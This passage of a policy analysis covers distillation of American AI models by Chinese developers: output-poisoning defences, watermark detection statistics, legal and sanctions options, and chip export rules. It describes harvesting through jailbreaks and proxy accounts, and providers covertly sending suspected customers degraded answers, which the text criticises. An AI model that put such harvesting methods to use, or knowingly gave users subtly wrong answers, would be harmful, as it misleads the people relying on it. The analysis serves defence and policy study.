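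Another defence, described by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is generated. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, training on the rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing. On GSM8K, they reported a fall from 57.7% to 8.6%, with no loss of accuracy for the teacher. But when Allouah and colleagues checked the quality of the published GSM8K traces, they found that rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to two. In practice, this defence mostly withheld the reasoning, so an auditor would lose about as much as if the teacher gave only its answers.

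Researchers have weakened several of these defences in published work, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests. Even a defence that worked would have drawbacks. Fedasiuk argues that limiting the American industry to models nobody could distil would protect two or three frontier companies at the expense of every other developer.

### Marks that survive training

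A watermark may let the provider show afterwards that a student trained on its text, though it doesn't stop the student from learning. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the usual method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a random-looking "green" part of the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In one short example, the watermarked text contained 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about 9.

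In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a student picks up a faint version of the same preference. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by another Llama model, and varied how many carried the watermark. The student's ordinary writing revealed little, because the green list changes with the preceding words and the student had learned to favour green tokens only when they followed word sequences it had seen in training. They therefore gave it new watermarked text of a similar kind and checked whether its next-token predictions favoured green tokens.

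Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple formula for judging the result. If γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g is the average green share of the student's predictions over n separate contexts, then

p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

The value p is an upper limit on the chance of seeing this many green tokens if the student had never learned from the marked text. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 51% of the student's predictions are green. Over 10,000 contexts, p is 0.14, which is too high to show that the student learned from the marked text. Over 100,000 contexts, p is about two in a billion.

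Sander and colleagues used a related test that needed little watermarked text. When they had the student's weights but didn't know which answers it had trained on, they got a p-value below one in 100,000 with 5% of the training data watermarked. Through an API, they needed about 10% and on the order of 10,000 requests. If they had the teacher's original answers, 1% was enough in either case. A provider that has linked a group of accounts to one developer could therefore run a much more sensitive test, provided it had watermarked the answers and kept copies. Further training on human-written text weakened the watermark but didn't erase it.

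This kind of test can give false positives if it counts phrases that the model repeats from its prompts. The prompts contain watermarked text, so repeating phrases from them produces green tokens even if the model never trained on watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted these repetitions, their API test gave such models average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

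A stronger watermark is easier to find but distorts the teacher's text more. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues use a proxy, much as antidistillation sampling does, to find the green tokens that a student is most likely to pick up. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. That is still weak grounds for an accusation, since a company that tested 100 innocent models at that threshold could expect up to one false match. At a much stronger setting, the teacher's accuracy was only 52%, compared with the 87% that Allouah and colleagues measured for the same model with no defence. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers they send to suspected harvesters. This spares most customers, but a student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, which leaves a fainter trace.

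*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts as a watermark. The watermark consists of passages about something that doesn't exist, so a model that can later give its details has probably trained on them. The method suits API testing because the tester only has to ask the model questions. However, it was designed for owners of copyrighted documents, and a provider that put made-up facts in its answers would mislead its customers.

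Even a very small p-value, like a resemblance in writing style, doesn't show how the watermarked text reached the student model. Gu, Li and colleagues also warn in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that others can imitate a company's watermark to discredit that company. The provider would still need account logs or other records to show who collected the answers.

### The watermarks Bessent described

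On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. MeriTalk reports that he also raised the possibility of sanctions for theft. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied the next day with *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), in which Chinese experts accused American officials of making groundless claims.

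If Bessent meant statistical watermarks, he could easily support the claim. He would need to say which provider had marked its outputs and since when, how many tokens the testers had scored, and what p-value they got. Results for models that nobody suspects would also help. The reports of his remarks include none of this. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, so a provider with a suitable key could run the more powerful version of the test. Outsiders would have to trust the result unless the provider shared its key with an independent tester.

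Bessent may have meant something looser than a watermark. According to *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫* (張, 2026), he told Axios in an October interview that Kimi thinks it is Claude and sometimes says so. Other models also give the wrong name, and this is much weaker evidence than a watermark. The studies of writing style make a better case that Moonshot's models learned from Claude, and Bessent's remark adds little to them until someone publishes a test.

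### Quietly worse answers for suspected customers

Most of these drawbacks would be smaller if a provider altered only the answers it sent to suspected harvesters. The US agencies recommend doing this without telling the suspects. Telling them would let them throw away the bad data or open new accounts, when they might otherwise waste a training run on it.

However, many suspects will be innocent. In the earlier screening example, 9,990 innocent accounts were still under suspicion after the first check. Suppose the provider used antidistillation sampling on all of them, each account asked 100 questions, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, as it did on GSM8K. The innocent customers would get about 50,000 extra wrong answers in total. A good second check that left 500 innocent accounts would reduce this to about 2,500, but those customers would still pay full price for a worse model.

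They would also have no reason to double-check their answers. A customer whose account has been closed can appeal or go to a competitor, but one who gets a subtly wrong dosage calculation may use it. Better-disguised defences make this worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace and keeps the rest coherent so that a distiller will find the changes hard to detect, which makes them hard for an honest user to detect as well.

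The objection is weaker if the provider changes only the reasoning and leaves the final answer alone, but many customers, such as a student learning algebra or an engineer checking a design, need the reasoning more than the answer. A light watermark is easier to defend because a customer who gets one by mistake loses very little. If the provider wants to do more to an account it only suspects, it can switch the account to summaries and tell the customer, so that an innocent customer can ask for the full reasoning back.

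## Contracts, sanctions and new laws against unauthorized distillation

A provider that has traced a group of accounts to a competitor can sue the competitor or ask the government to punish it. Congress passed the existing laws for other problems, so none of them fits distillation very well.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What they must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The provider | A customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | That customer, but not others who obtain the answers |
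| Copyright | The copyright owner | Someone copied original human expression | Very little of what a model writes |
| Trade-secret law | The secret's owner or prosecutors | A real secret, obtained by improper means | Perhaps hidden reasoning, or answers taken in bulk |
| Computer-fraud law | The provider or prosecutors | Access without permission | False accounts and stolen credentials |
| Entity List | A committee of officials | Reasonable cause to believe a company threatens US interests | Exports of chips and software, but probably not API access |
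| Financial sanctions | The president and the Treasury | A national emergency, or major theft of trade secrets | Property, payments and dealings with Americans |

### What a provider can do in court

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, which limits what looks like the simplest claim, breach of the providers' terms. Those terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from the output. But if a reseller in Singapore opens accounts in invented names and sells the answers to a laboratory in Beijing, the laboratory may never have agreed to the terms the reseller accepted.

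The provider would also find it hard to prove its loss. It was paid for the answers, so its loss is the business it lost because the competitor's model improved. To calculate that, the provider would need to know how much capability leaked. A judgment from an American court is also worth little if the competitor has no assets to seize in the United States.

Copyright law can also block a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against X, formerly Twitter, which had tried to use its terms to stop a company from copying and selling users' public posts. X didn't own the copyright in the posts, and the judge held that it couldn't use a contract to give itself similar rights. AI providers usually don't own copyright in their models' answers either. But X's posts were public, whereas an AI provider sends each answer to one customer, so a court might decide a distillation case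 differently.

A copyright claim is even weaker. American law protects only work with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-made picture, so an answer that a model wrote by itself has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, which leaves OpenAI with none to enforce. Even when a person wrote the text, copyright protects the wording and not the method, which is most of what a student model learns from a worked solution.

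*Distilling the arguments down*, a commentary on copyright, notes that AI companies now accuse competitors of evading technical measures meant to limit access. American law separately forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the provider would have to identify a copyrighted work that the lock protects. Its own software might qualify, although someone who harvests a model's outputs never receives a copy of that software.

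A trade-secret claim doesn't require a contract. The owner has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone obtained it by improper means such as deception. Reverse engineering alone doesn't count as improper. Reasoning traces that a provider hides might qualify as secrets, but the answers it sells to anyone who asks hardly would.

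A 2020 federal appeals court ruling suggests that the amount of data taken can matter as well. The software company Compulife let people look up individual insurance quotes online, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The court held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to taking a trade secret, even if each quote was public. The ruling is promising for AI providers because export law has no comparable way to consider harmless answers together. But Compulife's quotes gradually revealed its database, and an AI provider would have to explain what secret its model's answers reveal together. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats it as an open question whether outputs collected this way qualify as trade secrets.

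The same article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better, because the campaigns used false credentials to get around access restrictions. The law is much less useful against a customer who signs up honestly and then breaks the terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to use information on a computer don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

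CNAS adds that using false credentials may be wire fraud and that selling them may be a crime in many countries. It cites a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The customers made sexual deepfakes rather than training data, but the business worked much like the resellers that distillers use. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, which suggests how hard it would be to bring such people, or engineers in China, to court. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against large campaigns with links to a foreign state.

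### The Entity List and financial sanctions

The government can act without going to court. A committee of officials from several departments can vote to put a foreign company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign-policy interests. According to Just Security, the providers' account records already meet this fairly low standard. The officials wouldn't have to show that any student model had improved. Once the company was listed, exporters would need a licence to send it chips, software or anything else covered by the export rules, and Commerce would usually refuse.

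A listing would do little to stop the distillation. As CNAS points out, BIS doesn't currently treat API access as a controlled export, so an American provider might still be free to let a listed company query its models.

Z.ai's case supports this. BIS listed the company, under its older name Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and US agencies accuse it of distilling American models. The listing may have slowed the company by making chips harder to buy, but evidently didn't keep it far from the frontier.

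Companies can also get around a listing in other ways. Chinese companies have rented computing power through intermediaries and carried training data to data centres abroad. Research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon, cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted work. A BIS rule would automatically cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the bureau suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

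Financial sanctions can reach further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency and freeze a foreign company's property in the United States, after which Americans can't do business with it. An order under this law could also forbid American companies to answer a particular developer's requests, whether or not API access counts as an export. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, so such an order would matter mainly to cloud companies and resellers that check their customers less carefully.

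CNAS and Just Security both want the government to apply these powers in stages, but they disagree about where to start. Just Security would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then sanction individual engineers, executives and resellers, and freeze the developers' own property only if they kept distilling. CNAS would start with the resellers and ban American companies from providing AI services to the developers. Resellers depend on access the providers have forbidden, so officials could act against them without settling how much any model had gained from distillation. But resellers are easier to replace than developers. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

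A separate 2022 law requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly commit significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. To use it against distillation, officials would first have to establish that the outputs were trade secrets. Just Security therefore prefers the emergency powers.

Full sanctions on the developers could also hurt Americans who use their models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce training data for its own model, and many companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that sanctions would raise difficult questions for these users. A company that had already downloaded Moonshot's weights might never need to pay or contact the developer again, but its lawyers would still have to decide whether using the weights was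 legally safe.

### From a memorandum to a bill

The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum that its science director, Michael Kratsios, signed on 23 April 2026. In it, he accuses foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote that they used jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

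In the memorandum, the administration promised to share what it knew with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI largely fulfilled the promises about information and best practices. The last promise commits the administration to very little, and IAPS wants the administration to add specific penalties and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

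According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly followed up on 24 April by telling diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The Next Web noted that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, accepted that distillation campaigns raise real security concerns but called the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

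Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced a more detailed proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April: H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. According to its official title, the bill is meant to prevent foreign adversaries from threatening national security "by extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models".

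The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to train or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model

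Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Providers use much the same signs to detect harvesting, and officials who rely on them could flag innocent customers for the same reasons.

The definition has no minimum volume and doesn't require the student model to improve. A doctoral student in Germany who trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, in breach of terms that forbid it, would meet the definition. The bill's penalties could apply because they cover any foreign person who carries out an attack, not only people in China or Russia. An American who did the same would face none of them. Officials would probably never pursue the German student, but the risk of appearing on a public list of attackers might discourage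 the work. CNAS avoids most of this problem by limiting its definition to extraction "at scale" for a foreign adversary. The Center for Data Innovation also supports action but wants changes to protect legitimate research.

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and the businesses that supply them with false accounts. It would publish the attackers' names, and the president could choose whether to freeze their property. Just Security defends this discretion because the threat of sanctions gives the government bargaining power. It also supports the required report to Congress, since the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese company relies on distillation.

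One provision in the bill as introduced looks like a drafting mistake. Officials would have to vote within 210 days on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, but the vote would cover only attacks that took place after the first assessment was finished. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about a month of attacks and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. The president's power to freeze property isn't limited in this way.

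The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $35 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of five full-time staff and their operating expenses, and would affect very few additional people or companies. This suggests that any deterrent effect would have to come from a few prominent cases.

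Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it, and by early December there was no public sign that it had become law. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the standards agency NIST help develop federal guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

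No Chinese developer appears to have been punished for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the US government had put none on the Entity List for it by mid-October. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later, and no listing or financial sanction for distillation was publicly known by early December. Z.ai had been listed earlier, but for military work.

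### Punishing the fraud or restricting the models

People who agree that Chinese companies broke the rules still disagree about what the government should punish. Fedasiuk proposes punishing the fraud but not distillation itself. Prosecutors and sanctions officials would look for false accounts, stolen credentials and the businesses that sell them. They wouldn't have to measure leakage, and a researcher who openly used an account in her own name would face little risk of punishment. The approach wouldn't cover a company that bought conversations from honest customers, but such a company doesn't seem to have committed fraud.

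Sokhansanj wants evidence of added danger before any new restrictions, and doubts that officials could enforce a ban on distillation. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic even about stopping the existing trade. CNAS wants tougher action, but some of the best evidence for Uren's view is its finding that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. Anyone can also download free software for running such a business.

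Some politicians would rather discourage people from using the resulting models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Zhou sees a wider pattern in which Washington relies on technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for domestic competitors instead of a general ban on Chinese models. These measures could reduce Chinese companies' sales, but they would affect companies that didn't distil other models just as much as those that did.

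Open-model developers have the most to lose from a broad rule. Nathan Lambert worries in Interconnects that talk of "distillation attacks" will discredit a standard research method, and the broad definition in H.R. 8283 supports his concern. The bill describes authorized training as legitimate but lets each provider decide what is authorized, so a provider could widen what counts as an attack by changing its terms of use.

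Many people also find the providers' complaint hypocritical. American AI companies trained their models on text and pictures from the internet, often without permission and sometimes in ways that may have broken websites' terms. When Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". (His own company, xAI, has partly distilled OpenAI's technology.)

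Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has a security interest whatever the companies did. The point about fraud is a good one, because an author whose book ended up in a training set has a serious complaint, but not one about someone lying to get an account. The right to sue is less helpful to authors who can't afford a lawsuit.

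The charge of hypocrisy is much stronger against the claim that learning from a model's answers is itself theft. If a company may train on a novelist's work without permission, it is hard to explain why others need permission to train on the company's output. The security argument doesn't show that such learning is theft, because it would justify stopping a dangerous transfer even if the American company had consented to it. A provider can more consistently object to the deception than to the learning.

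### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry, which rejects the accusations, accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" on 27 July and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Senior American officials had just said that Chinese companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. The ministry also called on Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise describes NSTM-4 as a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

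The ministry could credibly retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals. Just Security considers this a more serious threat than restrictions on American AI companies, which sell little in China, because the United States can't yet process significant amounts of heavy rare earths itself. That risk, together with the trade truce, may help explain why American officials have talked about sanctions for months without imposing them.

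In private, Chinese officials have been more flexible. At the July talks in Chengdu, they reportedly expressed a willingness to act against theft, which is close to Fedasiuk's position, and there may be some room for an agreement about false accounts. CNAS cites a 2023 report in the *Beijing News* that selling ChatGPT registrations might be illegal in China as well. But the two governments would have to agree on what counts as proof. The Commerce Ministry says there is no evidence, and much of Washington's evidence may be classified or belong to the providers.

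The dispute apparently continued after the November summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the crackdown on distillation and new American chip restrictions were threatening Chinese developers' work. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

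## Judging whether controls work and which to combine

The forecast about Moonshot comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, which also contains the best field evidence so far on whether controls slow companies that distil. According to the version in The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that a person familiar with Moonshot said such safeguards had slowed its work too.

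### Safeguards and computing in the Reuters report

Reuters' sources blame the safeguards for delays that have already happened, but their claims about computing are forecasts. They say new American limits on renting chips abroad could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Moonshot's interval between major releases would double only if it lost overseas computing entirely. The rental limits took effect on 19 November, so they can hardly explain why a model due that month was late.

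The evidence about the safeguards is weak. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) points out that all the claims come from insiders. An insider may find it easier to blame American companies than his own company's engineering. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released that week, and a project of that size can run late for many reasons. And if GLM-5.3's gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, as Z.ai says, losing access to American models' answers shouldn't have hurt its successor much.

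Delaying a flagship model doesn't necessarily delay users' access to its capabilities, either. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that's true, Z.ai's users may have lost very little from the delay to GLM-5.5.

The account of Moonshot is somewhat more informative because it describes how a company reacted to safeguards. Constantin writes that Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Moonshot probably would not have changed teacher models if the safeguards had no effect. But if the new teachers are nearly as good, it lost only the time it took to switch.

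Counts of harvested answers don't help much in judging whether controls work. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million in September. The increase could mean that Moonshot was harvesting more or that Anthropic had become better at detecting it.

### The computing rule of 19 November

Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips owned by others, and KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips rented abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

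The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is meant to close that route. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later switched to Chinese ones.

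Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that they must also identify their end users. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think dealers there are more likely to divert them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

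The rule does not control model outputs, and it formally removes the control on model weights that the Biden administration added to the list in January 2025. Its licence requirement applies to the chips and what the data centre will do with them, so it avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, which made the June order to Anthropic so doubtful.

The limit is set at a level that affects pretraining much more than distillation. Suppose a developer gets all the computing that one data centre can provide without a licence, and each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the 750 chips manage 3 × 10¹⁷. Pretraining a model like DeepSeek's V3 would take

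3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about four months

and a model ten times as demanding would take more than three years. Fine-tuning V3 on the 57.6 billion tokens that Alibaba may have collected from Claude would take

6 × 37 billion × 57.6 billion ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 43,000 seconds, or about 12 hours

Real runs are less efficient, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. A developer with a good base model can distil a teacher within the limit.

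### What better evidence would look like

The simplest improvement would be to compare release intervals before and after a provider introduces a defence, using developers that didn't depend on that provider as a control group. Suppose the dependent developers go from 6 months between releases to 9, while the others go from 6 to 8. The defence then accounts for about one month of the three-month increase. Measuring how long each developer takes to reach a fixed score would be better still, since a company can keep to its release schedule by putting out a minor model.

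Other policy changes would complicate the comparison. In January 2026 the government eased its review of licences for some chips going to China, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Ten months later it tightened the rules on rented chips. Anyone who compared 2025 with 2026 would be measuring the effects of both these changes and the defences. Each company also makes only about two major releases a year, which leaves very few intervals to compare.

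Comparing protected and unprotected capabilities within the same student would avoid much of this, because changes in chip supply affect both. A provider might hide its model's reasoning on attack code but still show it on ordinary programming. If competitors' lag then grew by three months on attack code and by one on programming, hiding the reasoning probably added about two months. The estimate would be somewhat low, because a model that learns programming also gets better at hacking. A provider could make the test much stronger by choosing at random which of several similar skills to protect first.

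Kimi K3's weakness at browser attacks looked like evidence of this kind until GLM-5.3 came out weeks later. One model's weakness at a protected skill therefore doesn't reliably show how long the protection will last.

Resellers' prices would also help show whether screening works. If it does, resellers should have to charge more for access to a closed model, because they lose more accounts. Higher demand can also raise prices, so an analyst would need to know how much resellers were selling. A higher price would not necessarily deter anyone, since even three times the $2.9 million estimated earlier is a modest sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

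Judging controls by chip prices requires the prices that restricted buyers pay. The Business Times reports that an index price for renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. At the time, data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so chips may have become cheaper for everyone else while Chinese developers found them harder to get.

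### The controls side by side

Entries marked J in the table are judgements. The others rest on evidence, some of it from a single source or a small experiment.

| Control | Delay gained | Burden on lawful users | Ease of evasion | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and detection | Some, according to insiders; length unknown | J: moderate, mostly from false alarms | Fairly easy: operators replace banned accounts, and Moonshot changed teachers | J: high |
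| Summaries in place of full reasoning | Students learn less but still improve; months unknown | J: moderate, because answers are harder to check | J: fairly easy, by using a teacher that shows its reasoning | J: high |
| Answers worded to teach badly | About 5 points off an adaptive student's score in one mathematics test; months unknown | About 5 points off the teacher's score in the same test | Fairly easy for a student that adapts | J: low for anyone who has acted on a bad answer |
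| Sanctions on resellers and false accounts | J: weeks | J: low | J: easy, because new resellers appear | J: moderate |
| Access for approved users only | No clear delay in the one known case | High for everyone left out | J: hard at first | High: Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks |
| Limits on overseas computing | Six months or more per Moonshot release if access ends entirely, by an insider's forecast | Billions of dollars of cloud business | J: moderate | J: low once developers have moved to other chips |

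The known case of restricted access is Claude Mythos Preview. About five months passed before an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks by itself. That gap is within the four to seven months that AISI had found between GLM-5.2 and closed models that anyone could buy. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it doesn't seem to have slowed open-weight developers, although one case can't rule out a delay of a month or two.

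The research company SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that was computing for Chinese developers, which the rule was meant to stop, so the burden on lawful users is smaller than the total. But Nvidia reportedly also told its partners to halt server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia, where most customers have nothing to do with distillation.

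Smuggling also weakens the limits on computing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, well over a thousand times the new limit for a data centre. Those chips presumably belong to many companies, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure is SemiAnalysis's own estimate. Even so, smuggling on this scale makes it less certain that the rule would cut a large Chinese company off from computing.

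### How the controls affect one another

Limits on computing power make distillation more valuable. Suppose a developer can reach some skill in 2 months by distilling a closed model. Without a teacher, reinforcement learning takes 5 months if computing power is plentiful and 9 if it is scarce. A developer choosing the faster route would distill in both cases, saving 3 months in the first and 7 in the second.

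| | Computing plentiful | Computing scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher available | 2 months | 2 months |
| Teacher blocked | 5 months | 9 months |

In this invented case, limiting computing alone doesn't delay the developer, blocking the teacher alone delays it by 3 months, and doing both delays it by 7. Because the teacher saves the developer 3 months when computing is plentiful and 7 when it is scarce, a government that restricts chips should expect more attempts to harvest the teacher's outputs. Busbridge and colleagues' result on pretraining is consistent with this.

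Real developers face a less clear-cut choice than in this example. They need computing for pretraining either way, and those blocked from one teacher model usually move to a slightly worse one. But the example shows why the causes of a delay like GLM-5.5's are hard to separate, because how much the safeguards slow Z.ai depends partly on how much computing it has to train without a teacher.

The computing limits also push developers towards suppliers that Washington can't control. Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, and that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If Commerce withdrew the rule in a year, some of that business might never return.

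Tighter access to closed models can push ordinary users the same way. A company that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June has a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready. Fedasiuk mentions that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to run either kind, thinks American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models when they beat American ones on price. People who switch to a model on their own computers are no longer covered by the provider's safeguards, so a strict rule for closed models can increase unscreened AI use.

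### Choosing a package for three models

A basic package would include account checks, warnings shared between providers, and sanctions for fraud. A selective package would add summaries and filters for requests about a dangerous skill, while giving approved users full access. A broad package would also limit overseas computing. The figures in the table are invented. The last column shows each package's extra cost per extra month gained, compared with the previous package.

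| Package | Delay gained | Cost to lawful users | Cost of each extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 month | $5 million | $5 million |
| Selective | 2 months | $40 million | $35 million |
| Broad | 4 months | $400 million | $180 million |

For a general coding model, a month's delay prevents almost no harm, so even $5 million is hard to justify on safety grounds. The provider may still want the basic package to protect its sales, and false accounts are worth prosecuting anyway. Nothing in this case justifies giving suspected customers worse answers or banning foreign ones. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. For ordinary coding, that slowdown would help American providers commercially more than it would improve security.

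Suppose a model has strong cyberattack skills, and each month of delay prevents 20 break-ins that would cost their victims $3 million each, or $60 million in all. The selective package is then the best of the three. It prevents $120 million of harm for $40 million, while the broad one prevents $240 million for $400 million. If each break-in cost $10 million, the broad package would be the best.

The answer depends just as much on the length of the delay. If summaries and filters gained only an extra week, they would prevent about $15 million of harm at a cost of $35 million. A gain that small is quite possible for attack skills, because a developer can also train them by reinforcement learning. The best choice is probably a narrow version of the selective package, which filters requests to build attacks and leaves general programming alone. It would cost much less than $35 million if the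 filters were accurate, and the provider could relax them as soon as a free model was equally good. Even then, if nobody patches anything during a month's delay, the delay only postpones the break-ins.

A government can't aim the broad package at one model, because a limit on computing affects everything a country's developers build. It has to judge the package by all its effects, including those on the military uses that worry American officials, and by the costs to data centres. Preventing distillation could be at most a small part of the case for the package.

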